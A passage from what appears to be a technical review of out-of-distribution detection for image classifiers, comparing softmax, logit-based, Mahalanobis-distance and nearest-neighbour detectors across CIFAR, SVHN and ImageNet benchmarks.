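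The energy score also had mixed results. Over six OOD datasets, it lowered the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%. On SVHN, however, it improved FPR95, which is measured at the usual threshold, from 48.5% to 35.6%, but lowered AUROC, which covers all thresholds, from 91.9% to 91.0%. Which score is better can therefore depend on the metric, even for one pair of datasets.

### The Stanford experiment

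Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, on each of three ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They used the same three as OOD datasets, along with CelebA, TinyImageNet, STL-10 (everyday objects) and LSUN (scenes), with all images at 32 × 32 pixels. Of the 21 combinations, three pair a dataset with itself, and the researchers dropped two more because the classes overlapped. CIFAR-10 shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10, and CIFAR-100 has a group of classes for people, whose pictures resemble CelebA's faces. In the remaining sixteen pairs, the OOD images show new classes and come from a different dataset, though TinyImageNet still has a few classes similar to CIFAR's.

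In the main experiment, every network trained for 200 passes through its data with the same settings, and all the detectors used the same trained networks. The published figures are averages of three runs. The detectors were the softmax score, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a new method, Pairwise OOD Detection (POD). Mahalanobis distance is measured from an image's feature vector to the nearest class mean and scaled by a shared covariance matrix. POD stores 20 training images per class, averages the squared distances between the new image's features and those of each class's stored images, and takes the lowest average.

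No detector could use OOD images for tuning. The researchers knew of no principled way to choose ODIN's ε without them, so they set it to zero and fixed T at 1000, which makes ODIN in this comparison temperature scaling alone. They had good reason not to reuse an ε from another setting, because for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the value that worked best with all the training data worked very badly with a tenth of it, and vice versa.

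They then repeated the comparison with only 10% of the training images in each class, training each network for 1,000 passes instead of 200. The table shows the number of pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis beats softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
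| ODIN beats softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| POD beats Mahalanobis | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Mahalanobis distance looks like the best choice with all the data, but with a tenth of it, ODIN beat each of the other three detectors on 13 pairs. The AUROCs behind these counts make the comparison more complicated. The table lists them, in per cent, for the ten pairs with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset.

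| ID / OOD | Softmax, all data | ODIN, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | Softmax, 10% | ODIN, 10% | Mahalanobis, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 79.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 74.3 | 67.6 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10 / TinyImageNet | 90.0 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 |
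| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 93.2 | 94.1 | 94.9 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 80.7 | 81.2 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 52.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 / STL-10 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet | 81.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 65.0 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 / LSUN | 82.7 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 50.9 |

The six pairs with SVHN as ID were easy for all three detectors, whose AUROCs ranged from 94.8% to 97.0% with all the data and from 92.1% to 95.0% with a tenth of it.

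A win count gives a lead of 0.1 points the same weight as a lead of 29 points. Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on CIFAR-10 against SVHN by only 95.1% to 95.0%, and three of its seven wins with reduced data were ties on AUROC that the researchers broke with another metric. Such small margins probably mean little, since detection results vary between training runs. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, repeated runs of the same network differed much more in detection AUROC than in classification accuracy.

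Over all sixteen pairs, the mean AUROC with full data is 89.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 88.5% for ODIN and 88.4% for softmax. With a tenth of the data, the means are 77.6%, 77.8% and 77.2%. Mahalanobis distance scored lower than softmax on nine of the sixteen pairs, but its average was slightly higher because it led by more than 25 points on two pairs, both with SVHN as the OOD dataset. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the expected OOD images are house numbers or indoor scenes.

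Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline of Mahalanobis distance to its covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. A ResNet-34 feature vector has 512 numbers, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and the reduced CIFAR sets contain only 5,000 images. POD needs no covariance matrix and improved relative to Mahalanobis distance, which supports this explanation. But the features also got worse, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.3% to 37.4%. On the reduced CIFAR-10 set, POD reached only 76.2% against SVHN while Mahalanobis distance reached 89.7%, so even a poorly estimated covariance matrix evidently helped there.

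With all the data, softmax beat Mahalanobis distance on just two pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against STL-10. In both, the outliers are everyday objects much like those in the training set.

### Two toy datasets

To show that these reversals need not come from implementation details, the researchers built two datasets of points on a plane, each with two ID classes and a group of outliers. One detector uses the maximum softmax probability of a linear classifier, and the other uses the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify the ID test points perfectly.

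In the first dataset, all three groups are small round clusters on a diagonal line. The ID classes are centred at (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers at (6.5, 6.5). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The classifier's boundary crosses the diagonal about halfway between the ID classes, near (−6, −6). For two classes, the softmax score depends only on the distance d from this boundary:

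S = 1 / (1 + exp(−a·d))

where a is a positive constant set by training. The centres of both ID classes lie 5.7 from the boundary, and the centre of the outliers lies 17.7 from it, beyond the second class. If a = 1, the ID centres score 99.65% and the outlier centre scores 99.999998%. Every outlier scores higher than every ID point, so the AUROC is 0%. Distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%, because the outliers are about 12 away from the closest class and ID test points are close to their own.

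Using logits instead of probabilities might not help. If the classifier's two logits are equal and opposite, the maximum logit and −E also rise with distance from the boundary, so they fail in the same way.

In the second dataset, the outliers lie between the two ID classes. One class has nine points in a ring around (−5, −5) and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other has 15 points in a ring around (8, 8). Both rings have a radius of 2.5. The ten outliers lie around the origin, close to the six stray points. Half of the ID points are training data and half are test data.

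A boundary midway between the closest in-distribution points of the two classes would cross the diagonal near (2.7, 2.7). The centre of the outliers is 3.9 units from this boundary, while the stragglers and the nearest points of the other class are about 5 from it. The outliers therefore get the lowest softmax scores, and the AUROC is 100%.

Distance detects outliers poorly here because the ID classes are sparse and the stragglers are close to the outliers, which lie about 1.1 from the centre of the straggler group. Neighbouring points on the rings are 1.7 apart in one class and 1.0 in the other, and a test point's neighbours may also be test points. Many ID test points are therefore further from their nearest training point than the outliers are from theirs, which gives an AUROC of 32.5%.

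This second failure occurs with the nearest-point distance, but not with every distance. On the same data, the AUROC was 100% when the researchers averaged the distances to each class's training points and took the lower average, as POD does. It was 0% when they averaged over both classes together. The choice of distance therefore matters as much here as the choice between distance and confidence.

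### Small images and one architecture

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the task as usually posed is too broad. They recommend looking for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently, instead of testing each new method on selected pairs. The toy datasets support part of this argument. If outliers can lie anywhere, someone can always put them where a given score is high, so no fixed score can perform best on every possible dataset. This argument doesn't show how often real images fall in such places. The sixteen-pair experiment provides evidence about that, but it used tiny images and one architecture.

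The objection about small images is partly justified. The work on the maximum logit shows that a difference between methods may not show up on CIFAR-10 but can become large with hundreds of classes. A method could in principle be consistently best on large photographs without standing out on small images. But *OpenOOD v1.5* included ImageNet and still found no overall winner.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tests the effect of architecture more directly, comparing 22 scores on VGG-13 and a vision transformer. VGG-13 is a convolutional network, like ResNet-34, and builds up its features from small patches of the image. The vision transformer relates patches across the whole image and was pretrained on other data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted OOD datasets into near, middle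 and far groups using distances computed by a separate network.

On VGG-13, energy and maximum logit were most often among the best scores for near-OOD images. Scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the outliers grew less similar to the training data. This agrees with the two pairs on which softmax beat Mahalanobis distance in the Stanford experiment. On the transformer the pattern disappeared, and the leading scores mostly measured what is left of a feature vector after reconstructing it from its main directions. Adding an architecture made the results less uniform, which favours the Stanford group's conclusion over the objection, although the images were still mostly small.

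The same study gives some evidence that the variation is predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how well they line up with the classifier's weights. They used these measurements from VGG-13 networks to learn to predict a shortlist of promising scores for a ResNet-18, without any OOD images. The gap to the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller for the best score on the shortlist than for the strongest single fixed choice. This comparison favors the method, because a shortlist of about eight scores is judged by its best member. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the improvement was roughly 36% to 65%. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well, so the prediction worked only between closely related networks.

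### Logit scores since 2025

Researchers are still proposing new ways to combine logits. LogitGap, from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, takes the average gap between the largest logit and the next ones down. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest, the score is

S(x) = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ₌₂ᴺ (z₁ − zⱼ)

where N is the number of logits kept. The idea comes from a measured difference. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the top logit averaged 9.02 on ID images and 5.51 on SVHN, while the other logits averaged −0.12 and 0.84. Higher runner-up logits lower the gap, but they raise −E, so the energy score counts them in favour of the outlier.

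The paper's motivation for LogitGap is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. For example, the three-logit vectors (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50), given here approximately, both have a maximum softmax probability of 70%. But LogitGap discards the level too, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the gaps unchanged. Both vectors have a LogitGap score of 1.54, while −E is 0.92 for the first and 1.34 for the second. Any advantage over softmax must therefore come from how LogitGap weights the competing classes. If N covers every class, LogitGap ranks images exactly as ODIN's high-temperature approximation does.

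On that CIFAR-10 network, the average AUROC over six OOD datasets was 89.8% for softmax, 89.9% for maximum logit, 90.0% for energy and 90.6% for LogitGap. LogitGap, a new logit score, therefore improved on the 2016 softmax baseline by 0.8 points. Mahalanobis distance averaged 87.9%.

ImageNet leaves more room for improvement. The same paper tested CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. With ImageNet's classes as ID and three difficult OOD datasets, LogitGap had an average AUROC of 79.2%, compared with 77.2% for the softmax score. Its FPR95 was still about 75%, so about three in four OOD images were accepted as ID.

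Li and colleagues argue that no score computed from the logits can avoid this kind of error, because uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether any label fits. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. When the researchers used only such photographs as the ID group and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, logit scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error also occurs. On striped patterns from Textures, the classifier was as confident as on ID images, and every logit score they tried performed close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, logit scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%.

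## Mahalanobis distance on different ImageNet classifiers

The Stanford experiment varied the datasets and used one network architecture, but changing the classifier on the same datasets can alter a detector's results just as much. Müller and Hein applied Mahalanobis distance to two large ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet was the ID dataset, and the OOD dataset was NINCO, whose images show none of ImageNet's classes. The detector accepted 31.3% of the outliers with one classifier and 58.2% with the other, which was the more accurate of the two on ImageNet.

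### Class means and one shared covariance

The detector comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It first computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class k from the training images. It then subtracts from every training image's feature vector h the mean m of that image's own class, and pools what is left from all N images into a single covariance matrix:

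Σ = (1/N) ∑ᵢ (hᵢ − mᵢ)(hᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ

For a new image, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest, with a minus sign so that higher scores mean more ID-like:

dₖ(h) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

S(h) = −minₖ dₖ(h)

The classes share one covariance matrix because each class has too few images to estimate a separate one. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class.

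Lee and colleagues justify the method with a result from classical statistics. If the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax classifier might follow such distributions, but other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. They also found that assigning each image to its nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as the softmax. That is good evidence that the distance can identify the right class, but detection also requires deciding how large a distance makes an image out-of-distribution.

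The best results in the original Mahalanobis paper relied on two additions. One alters the image slightly to raise its score, as ODIN does. The other computes distances at several layers of the network and adds them up, with weights fitted on validation samples. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than the softmax score's 67.5% but much worse than ODIN's 13.5%. Altering the image alone lowered the distance's FPR95 to 7.7%, using several layers alone lowered it to 8.6%, and doing both lowered it to 3.6%. Most later work drops both additions and uses only the features just before the final layer.

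A small example shows how the distance weights different directions. Suppose a class has its mean at the origin and two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the mean, but their squared distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. In general, if aᵢ is the image's offset from the class mean along principal direction i, and λᵢ is the variance in that direction, then

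d(h) = ∑ᵢ aᵢ² / λᵢ

For ID images, each term in the squared distance averages about 1, however small the variance in that direction. A direction in which training images hardly differ therefore contributes as much to their distances as the direction in which they differ most. For an outlier, a shift of a given size increases the distance most in the directions with the lowest variance. This helps detection if a low-variance direction reflects something that all training images have in common, but hurts it if the direction reflects noise.

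### Two classifiers and the same outliers

The NINCO comparison uses two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-B, both trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K. SwinV2-B is a later design that builds its representation of the image from local windows. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and FPR95 on NINCO.

| | ViT-B/16 | SwinV2-B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 87.1% |
| Maximum softmax | 56.8% | 48.2% |
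| Maximum logit | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| Energy | 45.2% | 38.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, unit-length features | 35.7% | 31.3% |

SwinV2-B gives the better result with all three logit scores. The logits are computed from its features, so the features must contain useful information about the outliers that the plain distance uses poorly.

Müller and Hein trace the problem to the detector's two assumptions, that each class's features are normally distributed and that all classes have the same covariance. In high dimensions, normally distributed vectors all have nearly the same length. When they drew artificial feature vectors from the distributions fitted to SwinV2-B, the lengths in each class barely varied. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes. Along individual directions, the real features also had much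 heavier tails than a normal distribution. The ViT's features behaved roughly as the normality assumption predicts.

To test the second assumption, they measured how far each class's variance in a random direction differs from the shared variance. The average squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT, which corresponds to typical differences of about 51% and 22%.

An invented example shows how the detector can fail when classes have different variances. Class A has its mean at (10, 0, 0) and class B at (0, 30, 0). The third feature has a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance of that feature is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the shared standard deviation is 2.24. An outlier at (10, 0, 4) is 4 standard deviations from A's mean by A's standard deviation, but only 1.8 by the shared one. An ordinary image of class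 B at (0, 30, 6) is 2 standard deviations from B's mean by B's standard deviation, but 2.7 by the shared one. The detector therefore ranks the outlier as more ID-like than the ordinary image.

With SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis distance rose strongly with the length of an image's feature vector, whether the image was ID or OOD. Many of the OOD images in NINCO had short vectors, so the detector missed them. Artificially shortening the outliers' vectors made detection worse, and lengthening them improved it. The same effect explains why Mahalanobis distance sometimes misses plain black or single-colour images, which look easy to detect but activate the network weakly and so produce short vectors.

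### Scaling features to unit length

The repair, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing anything else:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The means, the covariance and the new image's distance all use the scaled vectors. After scaling, the third feature in the example above has a standard deviation of about 0.1 in both classes. The outlier lies 3.7 standard deviations from A's mean and the ordinary image lies 2.0 from B's, so the detector ranks them correctly.

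For SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the variance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12 and the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The 5% of ID images that the threshold rejects came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after, so false alarms became less concentrated in particular classes. Before scaling, the detector accepted at least 10% of the images for ten of the 17 kinds of artificial image, but after scaling it did so for none.

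Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. Scaling lowered the average FPR95 for 41 of them. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two ViTs trained with the same recipe as the ViT in the table, whose NINCO figure rose from 31.3% to 35.7% with scaling. The feature lengths of these ViTs were already well behaved, so scaling had little to correct and presumably discarded some useful information.

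### Subtracting a global Gaussian

An earlier repair addresses the weighting of directions instead of the lengths. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, adapted the likelihood ratio that Ren's 2019 paper had introduced for density models. They fit one more normal distribution to all training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

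RMDₖ(h) = dₖ(h) − d₀(h)

Here d₀ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, computed with the overall covariance. The detector again takes the smallest value over the classes. The result is called the relative Mahalanobis distance.

Where all classes have the same mean along a direction, the overall distribution is identical to each class's own, so the two distances share a term that cancels in the subtraction. Along a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class. An outlier's position then has fairly little effect on its distance to the overall distribution, and most of its excess distance remains after the subtraction.

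The cancelled terms matter because they add noise. Suppose 500 directions carry no information about whether an image is an outlier. If the features are normally distributed, these directions add 500 to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. An outlier whose informative directions add an extra 30 is then less than one standard deviation from a typical ID image.

Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They found that the OOD images had larger Mahalanobis distances than the ID images along the 120 directions with the most variance, and about the same distances along the rest. In a simulation where only one feature distinguished ID from OOD data, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.1% and the relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 100%.

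On real images the benefit depended on how the network had been trained. The table gives AUROCs.

| Network | ID / OOD | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained on the ID data only | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Wide ResNet, trained on the ID data only | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| ViT, pretrained, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% |
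| ViT, pretrained, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| ViT, pretrained and fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| ViT, pretrained and fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 98.8% |

Subtraction helped most when the ViT had never trained on the in-distribution classes, and hurt slightly after it had been fine-tuned on them. The researchers conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish the classes, which leaves little for the subtraction to cancel.

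The relative distance was also steadier during training. In an experiment on bacterial DNA, the AUROC of the plain distance peaked early at 66.2% and fell to 53.1% by the end, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with accuracy. The plain distance can therefore work less well with a more accurate classifier, even when the architecture and the data stay the same.

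On the 44 ImageNet classifiers, subtraction lowered the average FPR95 from 53.8% to 49.2% on NINCO, but only from 42.5% to 41.8% across all five OOD datasets. This fits its purpose of improving near-OOD detection, because NINCO is a near-OOD dataset and three of the other four are far-OOD. Adjusting the distance's covariance matrix can also help on near-OOD images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does this and reports an average AUROC of 79.8% on CIFAR near-OOD pairs, compared with 68.8% for the plain version.

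### How much the repairs leave

If a repair removed the dependence on the classifier, results would vary less between classifiers. The table summarises the NINCO results that Müller and Hein published for their 44 classifiers. The last column is the standard deviation across classifiers, calculated from those results.

| Detector | Average FPR95 | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
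| Maximum softmax | 58.9% | 29.0% | 79.0% | 12.6 points |
| Mahalanobis | 53.8% | 22.2% | 98.3% | 15.5 points |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 49.2% | 22.1% | 90.7% | 13.8 points |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 42.9% | 18.4% | 65.4% | 13.6 points |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 43.2% | 20.1% | 68.0% | 12.2 points |

Scaling to unit length lowers the average by 11 points but barely narrows the spread. Much of the narrowing comes from one unusually trained ResNet-50, on which the plain distance failed almost completely (98.3%). Without that network, the standard deviation falls only from 14.1 to 13.5 points. Combining the two repairs narrows the spread a little further without lowering the average.

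With scaling, the detector's performance varies across classifiers about as much as the softmax score's does, so most of the remaining variation is probably not specific to Mahalanobis distance. Some classifiers separate NINCO from ImageNet better than others. Scaling also makes a classifier's accuracy a better predictor of how well it detects out-of-distribution images. Across the 44 classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and FPR95 is about −0.6 for the plain distance and about −0.8 after scaling. Some accurate classifiers still make poor detectors, but this is less common.

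Pretraining data accounts for part of the remaining difference. With the plain distance, a SwinV2-B trained only on ImageNet-1k had an FPR95 of 63.3% on NINCO, not much worse than the 58.2% of the version pretrained on ImageNet-21K. After scaling, the figures were 52.2% and 31.3%. The larger dataset had evidently improved the features, but most of the improvement appeared only after scaling.

### Predicting success from ID features

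Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for properties of the ID features that predict whether the distance will work on a classifier, which an operator would want to know before choosing one. They tested more than 20 pretrained vision transformers with ImageNet as ID and the same five OOD datasets.

The results support the earlier account of relative distance, with one clear exception. The largest gains came from networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. For a ViT trained only on ImageNet-21K, subtraction lowered the average FPR95 from 53.2% to 39.8%. But it raised the average from 33.8% to 41.4% for DINOv2, which was trained without labels and had not been fine-tuned either.

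To find out which directions matter, the researchers recomputed the distance using only the K directions with the most variance, then only the K with the least. Some classifiers came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. For the ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, the low-variance directions gave the best result, whereas in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment they had mostly added noise. A fixed rule for discarding directions could therefore improve detection with one network but worsen it with another.

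A large average difference between ID and OOD images was not enough either. One version of BEiTv2, another vision transformer, separated the two groups more strongly than its sibling along many directions, yet detected outliers no better. The averages leave out how much the scores of ID images vary. Janiak and colleagues make this precise by splitting the squared distance into two factors:

d(h) = ‖h − μₖ‖² · W(h)

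The first factor is the squared ordinary distance, and the second, W, is the weight the covariance gives to the direction of the offset. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a squared ordinary distance of 4, but W is 0.25 for the first and 4 for the second. How much each factor varies among ID images depends on the network. The factors also tend to counteract each other, because images far from their class mean usually lie in directions with lower weights. No single property of the features captures both the variation and this relationship.

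The researchers nevertheless found a simple summary that tracks performance across networks. It multiplies two numbers:

- The local intrinsic dimension m estimates how many independent directions the features explore around a typical image. It uses the distances r₁ to rₖ from an image to its k = 50 nearest neighbours, m = −1 / [(1/k) ∑ⱼ log(rⱼ/rₖ)], averaged over images. In a space of many dimensions, most of the neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so the logarithms are close to zero and m is large.
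- The within-class spectral slope s describes how quickly the variance within classes falls from one principal direction to the next. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, in order from largest to smallest.

Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have a lower FPR95 for every tested version of the Mahalanobis distance. Computing the product requires no OOD images. However, the correlation comes from a modest number of transformers, many of them closely related, so it may not hold for other kinds of network.

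### Radial scaling

Unit-length scaling removes all information about length, which helped SwinV2-B and hurt the ViT. Janiak and colleagues generalise it with an adjustable exponent β:

φ(h) = h / ‖h‖^β

A vector of length r then has length r^(1−β) and keeps its direction. With β = 0 the vector is unchanged, and with β = 1 it has unit length. If two vectors have lengths 4 and 16, β = 0.5 reduces the difference by changing the lengths to 2 and 4. A negative exponent increases the difference, so β = −0.5 gives 8 and 64. The exponent that worked best varied widely between networks and between OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative.

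The paper chooses the exponent from ID data, because picking the best one directly would require outliers. It computes m|s| for a range of exponents between −2 and 2 and takes the most pronounced peak or trough in that range. This step is less well supported than the comparison across networks. Across networks, a lower product goes with better detection, but within one network the rule usually selects the exponent where the product is highest. The paper acknowledges that the relationship across networks need not determine the one within a network. It also gives a formula, using three ID measurements, for how the variability of the scores changes with β, but within a network the median rank correlation between formula and measurement was only 0.54, with a wide spread.

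The rule did slightly better than a fixed choice. Averaged over 21 networks and five OOD datasets, FPR95 was 40.4% for the plain distance, 37.6% with unit-length scaling and 37.2% with the chosen exponent. For the relative distance, the figures were 38.3%, 37.5% and 37.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from unit-length scaling, which needs no selection.

The methods differ more on some individual classifiers than they do on average. On a ViT-B/16 with the recipe that had been an exception for Müller and Hein, unit-length scaling again made detection worse, raising FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the rule kept it to 35.8%. On EVA02-L, a large transformer, the rule gave 40.2%, worse than both the plain distance (37.0%) and unit length (37.8%). On a version of BEiTv2 fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, the maximum logit gave 25.8%, better than any form of the distance.

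For what appears to be the same ViT and the same five OOD datasets, Müller and Hein report 84.5% accuracy and an average FPR95 of 25.7% with the plain distance, while Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% and 35.7%. The ten-point difference in FPR95 is larger than the average gain from any of the repairs over the five datasets, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

### Using the distances to the other classes

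All these detectors keep only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the distances to the other classes. They observed that an ID image tends to be close to one class and far from all the rest, while an outlier's distances are more even. Their score adds the variance of the distances over the classes to the unit-length version:

S(h) = −minₖ dₖ(ĥ) + α · Varₖ[dₖ(ĥ)]

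Suppose two images both have a smallest distance of 2 over four classes, so that distance alone does not distinguish them. The first image's distances are 2, 10, 10 and 10, with a variance of 12, and the second's are 2, 4, 4 and 4, with a variance of 0.75. With α = 0.1, their scores are −0.8 and −1.925, so the second image looks more like an outlier.

The score is based on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. For 1,000 classes, this arrangement needs at least 999 dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and Swin-B has 1,024, but ViT-B has only 768. Consistent with this requirement, average AUROC on ImageNet rose over Mahalanobis++ by 1.19 points for ResNet-50 and 1.20 for Swin-B, but by only 0.30 for ViT-B.

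Averaged over the three networks, FPR95 fell from 47.4% to 44.7%, but on Textures it rose slightly, from 35.3% to 35.8%. The variance alone was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 59.9%, so it only works as a supplement to the distance. Kim and Yoon tuned the variance's weight α separately for each network on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sources. On ResNet-50, raising α from the best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. The score brings back a setting that depends on the backbone, although the paper also describes a version without α that did about as well on ResNet-50.

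Methods that prune or rescale the activations depend far more on the backbone. In the same experiments, two of these methods, ASH-S and SCALE, had the best results on ResNet-50, but their average AUROCs on Swin-B were 23.2% and 63.6%.

### Using earlier layers

Features just before the final layer separate the known classes, but they may have lost information that would reveal an outlier. Lee and colleagues recovered some of it by adding up distances from several layers. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026) argue in *MM++* that a sum misses images whose early and late features each look ordinary but do not occur together in any training image.

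Their detector therefore joins the unit-length features of two layers into one vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. One layer is always the last before the classifier. The other is the layer where variation within classes most abruptly becomes concentrated in fewer directions, and choosing it requires only in-distribution data.

On a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as ID, average FPR95 over five OOD datasets fell from 46.9% with Mahalanobis++ to 36.0% with the multi-layer method. More than half of that improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 48.3% to 14.5%. On iNaturalist it rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.7%. Early layers respond to texture, so a large gain on surface patterns is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of improvement on outliers that differ mainly in their objects. X-Mahalanobis, which also uses several layers, did better, at 25.5%, but it fine-tunes the classifier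 and so is not post-hoc. It also assumes that every layer has the same number of features, which rules out Swin-T.

A long vector makes the covariance harder to estimate, and Hossain and colleagues deal with this by shrinkage, which mixes the matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction:

Σ′ = (1 − γ) Σ + γ v I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and a formula sets γ from the ID data. Shrinkage limits the influence of the directions with the smallest variance. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, v is 2.125. With γ = 0.1, the variances become 3.81 and 0.44, and the squared distances of the two points change from 1 and 16 to about 1.05 and 9.1.

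Shrinkage made a large difference in one test, which used an unbalanced version of ImageNet as in-distribution (ID) data and artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures as out-of-distribution (OOD) data, a covariate shift. The AUROC was 74.9% for Mahalanobis++, 76.1% with a second layer but no shrinkage, and 84.4% with both. Adding a third layer lowered performance, but adding more layers raised it again.

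Other evidence for using two layers is weaker. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined two layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and reports an average AUROC of 94.8%, above all the baselines in the study. But the detector's last stage was trained on 5,000 images from SVHN, one of the three OOD test sources, so the comparison with the baselines is unfair. Comparing two versions of Ray's detector is more useful. Adding a training penalty that pulls each class's features closer together improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC to 93.7%. The difference is small, but it is evidence against the idea that tighter classes always make outliers easier to detect.

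## Nearest neighbours and principal components, from CIFAR to ImageNet

Every repair to Mahalanobis distance still models each class with a mean and a shared covariance matrix. Two detectors from 2022 drop this model. One compares a new image directly with stored training images, and the other measures how much of the image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. On near-OOD images, both beat softmax confidence with CIFAR-10 but do worse than it with ImageNet. Unlike these two, a third approach, which trims the features before computing the logits, does better on ImageNet.

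### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard test of normality on the features of each class, and every class failed. With thousands of images, such a test also rejects normality when the departures are small and harmless, so this result alone doesn't show how much the Gaussian assumption harms detection.

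Their detector stores the feature vectors of the training images, scaled to unit length. If z is the unit-length vector of a new image, the score is

S(z) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

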